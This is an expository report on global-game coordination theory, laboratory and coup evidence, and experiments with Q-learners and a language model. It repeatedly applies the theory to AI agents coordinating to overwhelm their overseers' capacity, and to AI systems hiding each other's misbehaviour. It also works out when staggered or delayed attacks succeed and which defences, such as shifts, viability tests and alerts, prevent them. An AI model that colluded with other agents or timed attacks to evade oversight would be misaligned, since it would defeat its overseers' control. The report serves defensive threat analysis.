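If agents cannot see the shocks, they can't be sure that a regime that survived before is still strong enough to survive. Some agents with very low signals may attack even if they expect nobody else to. For a given amount of hidden change, sufficiently accurate private signals therefore restore a single outcome in the next period, as in the static game. If the hidden changes are small, however, equilibria close to all the earlier ones still exist, except that there may be a small attack where there was none before. Better private information can therefore first create multiple equilibria, by making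 agents give less weight to the regime's past survival, and later remove them.

A regime whose strength drifts from period to period is harder to analyse, because an agent can no longer combine all its signals into one number. Angeletos and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that new agents replace the old ones in every period. Each new agent knows that the regime has survived and receives one new signal of its current strength. A company that regularly replaced its AI agents with a new model would be in a similar position to the regime if the new agents learned only that oversight had held so far. Replacing the agents would not by itself remove the multiple equilibria, because the new agents would draw the same conclusion from the fact that oversight had held.

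In an earlier model by Morris and Shin (1999), the regime's strength also drifts, but everyone learns its exact value at the end of each period. Survival then adds nothing to what the agents know, so each period is a separate static game with one threshold. The outcome depends on whether survival is still useful common information about the regime's present strength.

### Waiting to see who moves first

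The models so far assume that an agent that attacked and failed could try again. A captured AI system might instead be retrained or shut down. Steiner (2006), in *Coordination Cycles*, studies repeated coordination in which a failed attempt can exclude a player from later rounds. Agents are then less willing to risk an attack now if their prospects of succeeding later are good. Suppose an agent that stays out of a failed attack keeps future opportunities worth v, which a captured agent loses. The chance of success it needs rises from c to (c + v)/(1 + v), and the critical strength falls from 1 − c to (1 − c)/(1 + v). If c is 0.6 and v is 0.1, the critical strength falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

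Agents may also wait to see what others do. In *Coordination and delay in global games*, Dasgupta (2007) lets players take an irreversible action early or late. Those who wait have accurate private information when they decide, but gain less if the action succeeds.

Write k for the gain lost by waiting, so that a late attacker receives 1 − k − c if the regime falls. In a limiting case worked here, the late signals are far more accurate than the early ones, and both kinds of error are tiny. An agent that waits will almost certainly learn whether the attack is going to succeed, so it attacks early only if it already puts the chance of success at c/(c + k) or more. An agent deciding late needs a chance of c/(1 − k). Counting both groups at the critical strength gives

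θ* = 1 − c²/((c + k)(1 − k))

When c is 0.6 and k is 0.2, this is about 0.44, compared with 0.40 if all agents must act at once. At that capacity, 250 of the 1,000 agents deviate early and about 188 of the remaining 750 follow. Overseers with a capacity of 0.42 would withstand a simultaneous attack but not a two-stage one.

The advantage to the attackers disappears if waiting does not reduce their gain, because nobody then moves early. It also disappears if waiting forfeits the whole gain, because nobody then moves late. The working paper *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta, 2001) likewise finds that successful coordination is most likely when delay forfeits an intermediate share of the gain. In its model, late movers see a noisy measure of how many moved early. Letting players choose when to act makes success more likely than forcing them all to act in the first period. Assigning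 them to the two periods in advance makes success less likely, because the first movers are then no longer the players with the most favourable signals.

Larson (2016), in *Strategic Delay in Global Games*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about delay that lowers payoffs only slightly. If waiting does not lower payoffs too much, players in the model can reach the outcome that is best for them whenever it is "worth waiting for", even where the static theory would select the safer outcome. Both results imply that agents that can choose when to act may overcome regimes that would survive a single simultaneous decision.

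### Fear of being left alone

Some joint efforts need continued participation rather than a single attack. For instance, two AI systems might have to hide each other's misbehaviour for months, while either could withdraw at any time. Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, analyses this kind of cooperation, where players can leave permanently and each observes current conditions with a small private error.

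Under common knowledge, cooperation can last whenever each player gains more by staying than by leaving, provided the other stays. With private errors, a player near the point of leaving cannot be sure that the other will stay, so the player must also consider the loss from being the only one left. A severe penalty for the last conspirator can then end cooperation that both players would prefer to continue.

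Private errors shrink the range of equilibria in Chassang's game but still leave more than one, whereas they leave only one in the static game with two players and two actions. Staying today is worth more if cooperation is likely to last, and how long it lasts depends on what the players expect of each other later. So different expectations about the future can support different cutoffs now.

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that the possibility of a permanent end can make a reputation useless even to a patient player whose actions everyone can see, although a reputation still helps under certain conditions. Overseers, who are the defenders here, therefore cannot assume that a long record of firmness will protect them.

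### Attacks in shifts

In Angeletos and colleagues' model, news that the regime has survived allows several equilibria. Such news can prevent all attacks if each agent has only one chance to act and the overseers spread those chances over time. *Diffusing Coordination Risk* (Basak and Zhou, 2020) divides the agents into groups that decide one after another, without seeing what earlier groups did. Before each group decides, a public "viability test" shows whether the regime has withstood the attacks so far. If the tests are frequent enough, no agent attacks a regime that has passed the latest test, whatever the agent's private signal.

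The argument starts with the last group, whose members know that the regime is still standing and that nobody will attack after them. If the group is small, even a fairly large share of it can do little damage, so the regime probably has enough strength left to survive. An agent at any possible cutoff would see too low a chance of success, so nobody in the group attacks. The group before it can work this out, which puts it in the same position, and the reasoning repeats back to the first group.

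Splitting the agents into a few groups may be enough to prevent an attack. In the running example, with a flat prior, a c of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.1, three groups are enough if the company gives its 1,000 agents access to sensitive systems in shifts. By this report's calculation, an agent at the cutoff in the last shift sees at most a 56% chance of success, whatever the earlier shifts did. It needs 60% to attack, so the attack unravels and oversight holds at every capacity above 0. With two shifts, the chance can reach 65%, which is enough for an attack. If the standard error is 0.01, the company needs 26 shifts, because well-informed agents learn less from each test.

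Borrowers do something similar when they spread their debts over many repayment dates. Each date that passes without a default reassures the lenders whose loans come due later. The protection depends on agents being unable to act outside their own shift, which would be hard to guarantee for AI systems that run continuously.

Publishing more than the test result could be harmful. If a finite number of agents knew θ, saw every earlier move, and all preferred a successful attack to none, each could attack knowing that later agents would see this and join in. Basak and Zhou point out that a defender whose interests conflict with the agents' may therefore want to conceal some information.

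### Early warnings and promises of information

*Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) drops the fixed order and lets agents choose when to attack. The defender promises a "timely disaster alert", a prompt public warning if the regime is heading for collapse. An earlier version, *Timely Persuasion* (Basak and Zhou, 2019), defines the alert as disclosing, on a set date, whether the regime will fall no matter what agents do from then on.

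An agent that waits can still attack if the alert comes, for a slightly lower payoff because of the delay, and avoids a failed attack if the alert does not come. This is the same comparison as in the calculation for Dasgupta's model. With c = 0.6 and a delay cost of 0.01, an agent attacks early only if it is more than 98% sure of success. Basak and Zhou also assume that agents always have some doubt about whether they are acting correctly. If the alert comes soon enough, waiting for it and following it is the only strategy that survives elimination.

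In Dasgupta's model, waiting helps the attackers because late movers can use what they have learned to tip a regime that is close to falling. Waiting helps the defender when agents attack only after an alert that the regime is already certain to fall. For this to work, overseers would need a reliable way to tell whether the regime is certain to fall, and agents would have to believe them.

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) proposes a policy that works in a wider class of games, including ones where agents can change their minds at random moments. While enough agents do what the defender wants, the defender says nothing. If too many begin to switch, it releases public evidence that will probably make agents slightly more confident in the regime, with a smaller chance of making them noticeably less confident.

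Honest evidence cannot, on average, raise the agents' belief that the regime is strong. But a test could have a 90% chance of raising that belief by one percentage point and a 10% chance of lowering it by nine. A series of such tests would probably move the agents towards the point where abstaining is best whatever the others do. Agents who foresee this expect later agents to abstain, so they have little reason to switch. In the main model, the defender never has to release the evidence.

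The pass-or-fail announcement in the static game worked only if the overseers committed to it in advance. Koh and colleagues design their tests so that the defender is willing to carry them out when the time comes. An unfavourable result never makes the agents so pessimistic that the policy stops working, so the defender has little reason to avoid running the next test. However, their main model assumes that the agents have no private information about the regime and that everyone sees how many agents have switched. If overseers learned of a deviation only after it had spread, their promise to run a test would not be credible, because they could not respond in time.

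## Evidence from people: laboratory games, coups and runs

The models predict what agents do when they reason correctly and know that the others do too. Experimenters can compare these predictions with what people do in the laboratory, because they set the regime's strength and the payoffs and know what each player saw. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only whether people attacked and whether the regime fell.

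### An attack game with 15 players

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested a version of Morris and Shin's currency game on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Each session had 15 players, who could not talk to one another. They chose between a safe action, which paid T points, and a risky one, which represented attacking the currency. The instructions called the actions A and B and did not mention speculation.

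The risky action earned a player Y points if enough players chose it and nothing otherwise. Y could range from 10 to 90, and a higher Y meant both a larger prize and a weaker regime. In most sessions, a successful attack needed 10 of the 15 players when Y was 40, 5 when Y was 60, and only one when Y was 76.

An attacker gives up T points for a chance of winning Y, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least T/Y. This ratio corresponds to the cost c in the regime game. When T was 20, the game had two equilibria for every Y between 20 and 76. A player who thinks every number of other attackers is equally likely would attack when Y is above 44.

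In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each player saw a private estimate that could be up to 10 points too high or too low. The players made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds, and after each round they learned the true values of Y and how many players had attacked. T was 20 in one half of each session and 50 in the other.

Most players used cutoffs. Among players new to the game, 92% of the sets of ten decisions fitted a cutoff and included no choice certain to be worse than the alternative. This share was about the same whether information was public or private, although the theory doesn't require cutoffs when Y is public.

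Cutoffs are not evidence that the players worked through the elimination argument. Heinemann and colleagues point out that a cutoff is also the best response to players who choose at random. They cite other experiments in which people reasoned through at most three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the earlier example, three rounds of elimination still do not settle the choice for most signals between 0 and 1.

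The level of the cutoffs fitted the theory less well. Players attacked above the cutoff, so a lower number means that they were more aggressive:

| Safe payoff, T | Attackers needed at Y = 40 | Predicted cutoff, private estimates | Observed cutoff, private estimates | Observed cutoff, Y public | Best cutoff for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 20 |
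| 50 | 6 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 50 |

With private estimates and a safe payoff of 20, the prediction was close. With a safe payoff of 50, players attacked much more readily than predicted. The higher safe payoff did make them more cautious, as the theory says it should, and so in most cases did the need for more attackers. (Only four sessions used the version that needed 6 attackers.)

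### Public information did not make attacks unpredictable

When everyone knows Y, the theory allows either outcome throughout the middle range, so groups could have differed too much for an observer to predict when attacks would succeed. But groups with public information quickly settled on a threshold and kept to it. In 24 of their 26 half-sessions, a single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones.

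Thresholds varied between sessions about as much with public information as with private information. According to the working paper, attacks were slightly more predictable with public information, but the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), describes predictability as about the same.

Public information lowered the threshold for a successful attack by about 2.5 points compared with private estimates, which added about 3 percentage points to the probability that the regime would fall.

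The thresholds also depended on a group's history, although the theory predicts a single cutoff regardless of history. When T was 20, the threshold was about 5 points lower in groups that had already played with T at 50. Attacks near the safe payoff need fewer participants when T is 50, so succeeding in them may have taught the players to trust one another.

Heinemann and colleagues found that the cutoffs under public information fit those of players who expect each of the others to attack with a probability of two thirds. In the version that needed 10 attackers at Y = 40, this belief gives cutoffs of 40 and 52, close to the observed 37.8 and 52.6. But they chose two thirds after seeing the data, so the close fit is not an independent test.

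A later experiment by Kim and Palfrey (2023) produced far fewer successful attacks. Under common knowledge, its subjects reached the crisis outcome only 12% of the time, according to *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang 2024), which compares people with trading algorithms. Yang contrasts this with a theoretical 50%, but the existence of two equilibria does not by itself determine how likely each one is.

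The average thresholds in Heinemann and colleagues' harder version imply a much higher rate. With Y public, attacks succeeded over roughly 63% of the range with two equilibria when T was 20, and 89% when T was 50. How well people coordinate on an attack therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the game, and none of these percentages measures a general human tendency.

### More accurate signals made people bolder

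Heinemann and colleagues compared private estimates with full public information but did not vary how accurate the private estimates were. Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied that accuracy in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, with 202 students at New York University who played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds.

Attacking cost 18 tokens, and a successful attack paid an amount V, which the computer drew each round from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50. If V was between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both players joined. The pair would therefore do best by both attacking whenever V was above 18. A player who thought the other had a 50% chance of attacking would attack only when V was above 36, which is the risk-dominant cutoff.

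Some students knew V exactly, and the others received private signals of different accuracy. The results for the 144 students who did not also have to state their beliefs were:

| Standard error of the signal | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (V known to both) | Several equilibria | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

The theory predicts that less accurate signals should make these players more willing to attack. They know that V averages 50, well above the cost of 18, and they rely more on this average when their signals are poor. As the signals improve, the average matters less, and a player at the cutoff comes closer to thinking that the other is equally likely to attack or not. The predicted cutoff therefore rises towards 36.

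The students were instead most willing to attack when they had the best information. When both players knew V, more than 77% of them used the cutoff of 18, which is best for the pair. The observed cutoffs for signals with standard errors of 10 and 20 did not differ significantly, so the clear contrast is between very accurate signals and these two less accurate kinds.

As in the 15-player game, nearly all the students with private signals (about 93%) used a cutoff. Those with the most accurate signals earned 34.5 tokens on average, compared with the 23.6 they could have expected by following the theory. Those with the least accurate signals earned slightly less than they could have expected by following it.

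Szkup and Trevino explain the reversal by what people believe about one another. They asked another 58 students to estimate V and the likelihood that the other player had attacked. The students' estimates of V were accurate on average, but the students were too optimistic about the other player when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were poor. Szkup and Trevino call these biases "sentiments".

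The cutoffs roughly show the size of the bias. A player who attacks at V = 27.6 with an almost exact signal behaves as if the other will join with a probability of about 65%, because 18 is 65% of 27.6. In the theory, the player would put this probability at about 50%. The 65% is close to the two thirds that fitted the 15-player game, but the games differ in so many ways that this may be a coincidence.

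Playing with the same partner for 50 rounds could itself build trust, so Szkup and Trevino ran a check with accurate signals in which the players changed partners every round. They found similar cutoffs. They also note that coordination is usually easier with two players than with many, so their results show the direction of the effect better than its size.

A later experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in dealing with another player rather than in interpreting a signal. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, compared a simple game with a version of the task that people did alone. People acquired too much information in both, but they relied too heavily on their private information only in the game.

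These biases matter for the regime model because even a modest mistake about the other agents can move the critical strength, as in the example of the 1,000 AI agents. If agents behaved like the students in Szkup and Trevino's experiment, better private information could make them more likely to attack where the theory predicts the opposite.

### Which theory of beliefs fits best?

In the usual game, where all players have the same payoffs, the global-game prediction is also the best response for a player who thinks every possible share of attackers is equally likely. An experiment with such a game can't show whether people follow the global-game prediction or respond to that belief.

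Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, gave the players different payoffs to separate the global-game solution from the best response to the uniform belief. The best response predicted individual choices better, so this shortcut may describe people better than the full theory. Baker and colleagues also cite experiments by Helland and colleagues (2021), in which models of limited reasoning, where each player assumes that the others think fewer steps ahead, often explained behaviour better than the global game.

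### After a failed attack

Shurchkov (2012), in *Coordination and learning in dynamic global games*, tested a two-stage version of the repeated game. Players attacked more in the first stage than the theory predicts, apparently because of their beliefs about the other players rather than a taste for attacking.

If the first attack failed, players became less aggressive in the second stage, as expected if they inferred that the regime was strong. When they also received new and more precise information after the failure, they became more aggressive again. Both results fit Angeletos and colleagues' model, in which the regime's survival discourages agents from attacking until new private signals make that survival less important. But two stages are too few to test the model's predictions about long quiet phases or the timing of later attacks.

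*Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* (Shurchkov, 2016) reports a second experiment with a two-stage game, this time with an announcement by an outsider who knew nothing about the regime. This made the announcement a sunspot, yet it significantly changed the probability of a successful attack when the theory allowed several equilibria.

Shurchkov's players changed their behaviour when someone gave them a cue, even though it contained no information about their chances. This qualifies the finding that public information did not make attacks unpredictable, because Heinemann and colleagues' players, who settled on stable thresholds, had no outside cue.

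### Estimating the game from coups

Baker and colleagues fit the regime game to records of real coups from the Cline Center Coup d'État Project, which cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Each observation is one country in one year. Coup attempts took place in 839 of the 10,764 observations and succeeded in 376.

The first part of the model concerns whether a coup is attractive. Let b be what participants gain from a successful coup divided by what they lose from a failed one. Baker and colleagues write b as m, a weighted sum of a country's characteristics such as income and economic growth, plus a random term with a standard deviation of 1. They assume an attempt takes place whenever b is above 0, so the probability of an attempt is Φ(m).

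The second part concerns whether the regime can withstand the attempt. Its strength θ is another weighted sum, z, plus its own random term, again with a standard deviation of 1. The cost of attacking is c = 1/(1 + b), so when private signals are very accurate, the formula θ* = 1 − c becomes

θ* = b/(1 + b)

and the attempt succeeds with probability

Φ(b/(1 + b) − z)

For example, if z is 0.40, an attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding when b is 0.2 and a 54% chance when b is 1. Nobody observes b, so the computer averages this probability over many simulated values of b. It then finds the weights that make the recorded attempts and outcomes most likely.

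Attempts and outcomes alone can't show how accurate the plotters' signals were. For that, the model also needs the size of each attack. The records rarely contain this, so Baker and colleagues infer it from how the data classify each coup:

| Recorded type | Assumed participation | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | Below 10% | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 10% to 90% | 254 | 305 |
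| Popular | Above 90% | 11 | 71 |

With perfectly accurate signals, everyone would join a coup that was going to succeed and nobody would join one that was going to fail. A failed coup with many participants, or a successful one with few, therefore suggests that the signals were inaccurate.

In the simplest version of the model, the signals have an estimated standard error of about 1.02, nearly the same as the standard deviation of the random term in the regime's strength. For versions that include country characteristics, the paper's text gives about 1.75, but the coefficients in its table imply a value closer to 1. All of these values are below about 2.51, the maximum allowed by the earlier condition for a single equilibrium when the shared prior has a precision of 1.

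### What the coup estimates show

Including country characteristics reduces the sample to 5,076 observations with 398 coups, because some data are missing. Coup attempts were less common in richer, faster-growing and more democratic countries, and under regimes that had lasted longer. In the model, these differences arise because the gain from a successful coup is lower.

The estimates for regime strength are less certain, because only the years with a coup provide information about it. Coup-proofing, the measures governments take to protect themselves from coups, is associated with weaker regimes. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments may adopt these measures because they are already vulnerable.

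They also use the model to simulate alternative histories:

- **More democracy:** an increase of one standard deviation in the democracy index reduces the number of coups by about 7%, from 398 to 370.
- **More coup-proofing:** an increase of one standard deviation leaves the number of coups unchanged but raises the number of successful ones from 173 to about 200. This follows from the link between coup-proofing and weakness, so it does not show that the measures backfire.
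- **More reliable information:** an increase of one standard deviation hardly changes how many coups succeed, but the number of popular coups that fail drops from 3 to about 1.

Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions. In the model, the number of attempts depends only on b, so neither the regime's strength nor the quality of information can affect it. Real plotters might never try if they believed that a regime was too strong to overthrow.

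The model also treats each country in each year as a separate game, so plotters learn nothing from a regime's survival. The main estimates assume that coup-proofing doesn't affect what plotters would gain, and that the unrecorded influences on b are unrelated to those on strength. The second assumption would be wrong if, for example, an unrecorded split in the army both made a coup more attractive and weakened the government.

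Treating every popular coup as having more than 90% participation is also crude, and the estimated accuracy of signals changes when Baker and colleagues use other cutoffs. Their results for what makes coups attractive and regimes strong are more stable. But they assume that the global game selects the outcome, so we can't use their estimates to test whether real plotters behave as the game predicts.

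### Runs on funds and banks

Investors in a mutual fund can face a problem similar to that of attackers in the regime game. Suppose that 100 investors each have $1 in a fund, and that the fund loses 20% of the value of any assets it sells quickly. If 40 investors withdraw their money at full value, the fund must sell $50 of assets to pay them $40. The other 60 investors are left with $50, or about 83 cents each. If the fund could sell its assets at full value, they would still have $1 each.

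Each investor in the first fund therefore has more reason to leave if others are leaving, which is strategic complementarity. In the second fund, other investors' withdrawals make no difference. If complementarity affects behaviour, the same bad news should cause larger withdrawals from funds with illiquid assets, which are hard to sell quickly. In *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility* (2010), Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang used mutual fund withdrawals as evidence of complementarity.

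Comparing funds in this way is more informative than observing that investors leave after bad results, since they might do so without thinking about one another. But the comparison also has to rule out other differences between the funds. Past losses might predict future losses better in illiquid funds, or these funds might attract more nervous investors.

Baker and colleagues mention two related studies of runs. Schroth and colleagues (2014) estimated a model of runs using data from the crisis in asset-backed commercial paper, a type of short-term debt secured by other assets. Cipriani and colleagues (2024) used detailed payment records to identify bank runs and distinguish the effects of bank weakness from those of coordination among depositors.

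### Why field data rarely separate weakness from coordination

In the regime game, weakness and coordination usually cause a collapse together. In the running example, a regime with a strength of 0.30 falls because it is below the critical strength, but it would have survived if fewer than 30% of the agents had attacked. Its collapse is therefore due to both its weakness and the agents' expectations of one another.

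A more practical question is what changed before the collapse. Suppose that a regime with a strength of 0.50 has been stable, and consider two possible causes of its fall, using the earlier examples with private errors of 0.1:

| What changed | Strength, θ | Critical strength, θ* | Share attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime became weaker | 0.30 | 0.40 | 77% |
| A pessimistic public report appeared | 0.50 | 0.55 | 73% |

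An observer would see a large attack and a collapse in both cases. The observer could not use the public report to tell the two cases apart either, because a pessimistic report is also more likely when the regime really has become weaker.

The agents' private signals would distinguish the two cases, averaging about 0.30 in the first and 0.50 in the second, but records of coups and runs almost never include these signals. Researchers have to infer what people knew from what they did, which requires assuming how people turn information into actions. The laboratory results show that such assumptions are risky, because the students' cutoffs changed with the accuracy of their signals in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

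Field researchers also need to check that people had a reason to join a larger attack. The regime game assumes that only attackers gain from success. If everyone benefits when a government falls, people who expect a larger protest may stay home and let others take the risk.

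## Experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Researchers have also run coordination games with software in place of students. They can repeat a game thousands of times, change one setting at a time, and sometimes read the reasoning behind a choice. In all the experiments described here, researchers assigned the agents their payoffs or goals, so the results can show how agents coordinate once they have a reason to attack, but not whether AI systems would develop such a reason.

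### Learning to attack by trial and error

Yang had pairs of Q-learning programs play the two-player game that Szkup and Trevino had given to students. As before, attacking costs 18 points and a successful attack pays V, which averages 50. Both traders must attack to succeed unless V is above 100. A lower cutoff again means a more aggressive trader.

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of the game. It keeps a table that estimates the payoff from each action after each possible signal, and it normally takes the action with the higher estimate. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

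new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × payoff received

The learning rate w determines how much the latest result counts. In Yang's main experiments, w is 0.01. If a trader's estimate for attacking is 20 and the attack fails, costing 18, the estimate drops to 19.62. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would drop to 16.2.

The program must sometimes take the action that looks worse, or it would never correct a wrong estimate. Yang's traders choose at random at first, but the share of random choices falls to 37% after 100,000 rounds and to less than 1% after 500,000. The traders don't reason about each other and receive no information that another trader exists. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and recorded the strategies the traders settled on.

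In the first test, V stayed the same for a whole session and the traders received no signals. They could learn the value of V from their payoffs, so this was close to a game with common knowledge. In theory, this game has two equilibria when V is between 18 and 100, but the traders almost always learned to attack when V was well above 36 and rarely did when V was below 36.

The cutoff of 36 is the risk-dominant one, and it results from how the traders learn. A trader that chooses at random attacks half the time, so attacking alongside it earns V/2 − 18 on average, which is positive only if V is above 36. By the time the random choices become rare, each trader already prefers the action that did better against a random partner. The result depends on a long period of experimentation. When Yang made the random choices fade after about ten rounds, the traders rarely learned to attack together.

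### Cutoffs compared with theory and people

In the main test, V changed every round and each trader saw a private signal of it, which Yang rounded to one of a fixed number of values. With 90 possible values, the cutoffs were:

| Standard error of the signal | Theory | Q-learners | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria; 36.0 is risk-dominant | 35.1 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
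| 10 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 26.8 | 35.8 |

Unlike the students, the Q-learners attacked more readily when their signals were poor, as the theory predicts. But with the two poorer kinds of signal, they were much more cautious than it predicts. Yang points out that each one could have earned more by lowering its own cutoff.

A calculation suggests that the traders stopped experimenting before their cutoffs could reach the theoretical ones. Against a partner that attacks at random, the best cutoffs for signals with standard errors of 1, 10 and 20 are about 36.0, 35.4 and 33.5. Each learned cutoff lies between this starting point and the theoretical cutoff. Once both traders use cutoffs, a trader with a low signal has more reason to attack than it did against a random partner, because V averages 50 and the other trader has probably seen a higher signal. The payoffs therefore push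 both cutoffs down, but only while the traders still experiment. If one trader attacks at a low signal and the other doesn't join, the first trader lowers its estimate of the payoff from attacking at that signal and may never try again.

The AI traders' cutoffs also varied much less between sessions than the students' cutoffs varied between individuals, with standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.4 points in the table's four settings, compared with 5.9 to 9.1 for the students. Yang concludes that attacks by AI traders are more predictable. This may not hold for real markets, because the two traders in each session ran the same program with the same settings, while students differ from one another.

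The effect of better information depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate, w | No error | Standard error 1 | Standard error 10 | Standard error 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 34.1 | 26.8 |
| 0.05 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| 0.10 | 41.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 63.2 |

Poor signals made the traders more aggressive at the slowest learning rate but far more cautious at the fastest. Yang recommends that regulators give AI traders accurate private information to prevent crises, but following this advice would make attacks more likely at a learning rate of 0.1.

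Luck affects fast learners more. With a standard error of 20, the payoff from a joint attack at a given signal has a standard deviation of about 19 points. A trader's estimate of the payoff from attacking then keeps fluctuating by about 4 points at a learning rate of 0.1, but by only about 1 point at 0.01. Abstaining always pays 0, so its estimate soon settles. Whenever bad luck takes the estimate for attacking below 0, the trader stops attacking and has few chances to correct the mistake. Its partner's attacks then fail more often, so the partner attacks less too.

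### Public signals and irrelevant ones

If both traders see the same noisy signal of V, they can in theory coordinate on many different cutoffs. Yang's traders settled on average cutoffs of 35.0, 34.3 and 32.4 for signals with standard errors of 1, 10 and 20, all about one point below the best cutoff against a random partner. When both traders use the same cutoff on the same signal, neither gains by changing it alone, so they have little reason to move further.

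With the least accurate signals, public information raised the cutoff from 26.8 to 32.4, so attacks became less likely. It also roughly doubled the variation between sessions, from 0.8 to at most 1.8. Yang describes this as a trade-off between preventing crises and predicting them. The outcome was still far more predictable than the theory requires, much as in the laboratory games with people.

When the traders received a private and a public signal of equal quality, they responded more strongly to the public one. With a standard error of 20, their response to the public signal was over four times as strong as their response to the private one when signals could take only ten values, but about 23% stronger when signals could take 90.

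Yang also replaced the signals with sunspots, which are random numbers unrelated to V. When each trader saw a different number, some pairs learned to attack after low numbers and abstain after high ones. When both saw the same number, they attacked regardless of its value. Yang interprets both results as evidence that the traders mistake noise for information.

The result with private numbers supports this interpretation better. Traders who always attack are ignoring the number, which is sensible in this game if they have no information about V. V is high enough on average that attacking earns about 19 points a round even against a partner that attacks at random. A fairer test of public sunspots would use payoffs at which neither action is clearly better without information.

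### Thirty investors and one fund

Anand and colleagues compared Q-learners with a language model in a game based on the mutual fund problem from the previous section. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either redeem their shares now for 1 or stay. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25. An investor who stays receives 2θ if nobody redeems and less if others do. Here θ measures the fund's performance, and redeeming corresponds to attacking.

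At θ = 0.55, for example, staying pays 1.10 if nobody else redeems but 0.72 if all 29 others do, and an investor should redeem if it expects more than 13 others to redeem. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.76. Between these values, the game with common knowledge has two equilibria.

Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learners for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. Their language model was DeepSeek's R1-0528, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the 30 investors was a separate request to the model with no memory of earlier games. The prompt gave the payoff formula and told the model to maximise its return. Anand and colleagues tested 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1 and ran the language-model experiment three times, which gave 90 decisions at each value.

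When θ was known, both kinds of agent made the right choice wherever one action was always better. In the range with two equilibria, the Q-learners switched together from redeeming to staying at θ ≈ 0.558 in every training run. This is the best cutoff for an investor who thinks each of the others will choose at random.

That belief differs from the one behind the global-game prediction. If 29 investors each toss a coin, the number who redeem will almost always be close to half. In a global game, the agent at the cutoff considers every number from 0 to 29 equally likely, which gives a cutoff of about 0.572 in this game. Yang's experiment could not distinguish between the two beliefs, because they are the same when there is only one other player.

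The difference is small in the fund game but could be large in the regime game. Suppose 1,000 Q-learners start by attacking at random against a regime of known strength. About 500 attack in each round, so attacks succeed whenever θ is clearly below 0.5, and the learners should come to prefer attacking such regimes at any c below 1. The critical strength would then be about 0.5 whether c was 0.6 or 0.9, whereas in the global game it is 0.4 when c is 0.6 and 0.1 when c is 0.9. No experiment has tested this extrapolation, but if it holds, a heavier penalty might not deter agents that learned during a period of random attacks.

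The 30 copies of the language model did not coordinate in the middle range. Some redeemed and others stayed, although they had received identical prompts and Anand and colleagues had set the randomness of their answers to the minimum. Tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to make their reasoning diverge.

Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the copies' reasoning at θ = 0.55. Some copies stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Other copies redeemed because they expected everybody to play safe, assumed that the rest were equally likely to redeem or stay, or looked for the action with the least bad worst case. The copies generally did the arithmetic correctly, but the prompt gave them no basis for choosing among several reasonable ways to predict what the others would do.

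When the prompt described an abstract choice between actions A and B instead of a fund, more copies expected the efficient outcome and fewer redeemed. Anand and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may make language models more cautious when a question involves money.

### Private signals brought the copies together

In the next experiment, the prompt told each copy that θ was unknown and gave it a private estimate with an error of at most 0.01 or 0.05. The copies now coordinated around the theoretical cutoff with both sizes of error. At θ = 0.55 with the larger error, all 30 copies expected the others to redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, a split that Anand and colleagues attribute to the copies' different signals.

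In that example, the theory predicts that 21 or 22 of the 30 investors would redeem on average. The actual number, 16, is fairly low, but it comes from a single round. Over the whole range of θ, the average share of redemptions followed the prediction closely.

This is the most direct evidence that a language model can behave as the theory of global games predicts. However, the model may have recognised the game. It mentioned global games in some of its reasoning, economists have published on them for three decades, and the prompt described the error distribution as a textbook would. Anand and colleagues varied the prompt's wording only in the version where θ was known. An AI agent inside a company would have to estimate the overseers' capacity itself, without being told how the other agents' errors were distributed.

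With very accurate signals, the Q-learners also stayed close to the prediction. With the larger error, they redeemed more often than predicted, and investors with different signals still made different choices after long training.

### Learners avoid the action that sometimes goes badly wrong

In another version, θ was the probability that the fund would succeed. An investor who stayed received a share of the full return if the fund succeeded and nothing if it failed. The average payoff from staying was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should not change its behaviour.

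At θ = 0.60, the language model calculated in its written reasoning that staying stops being worthwhile at exactly 20 redemptions, which matches the formula. But the Q-learners kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85, even though staying is the better action above 0.76 whatever the others do.

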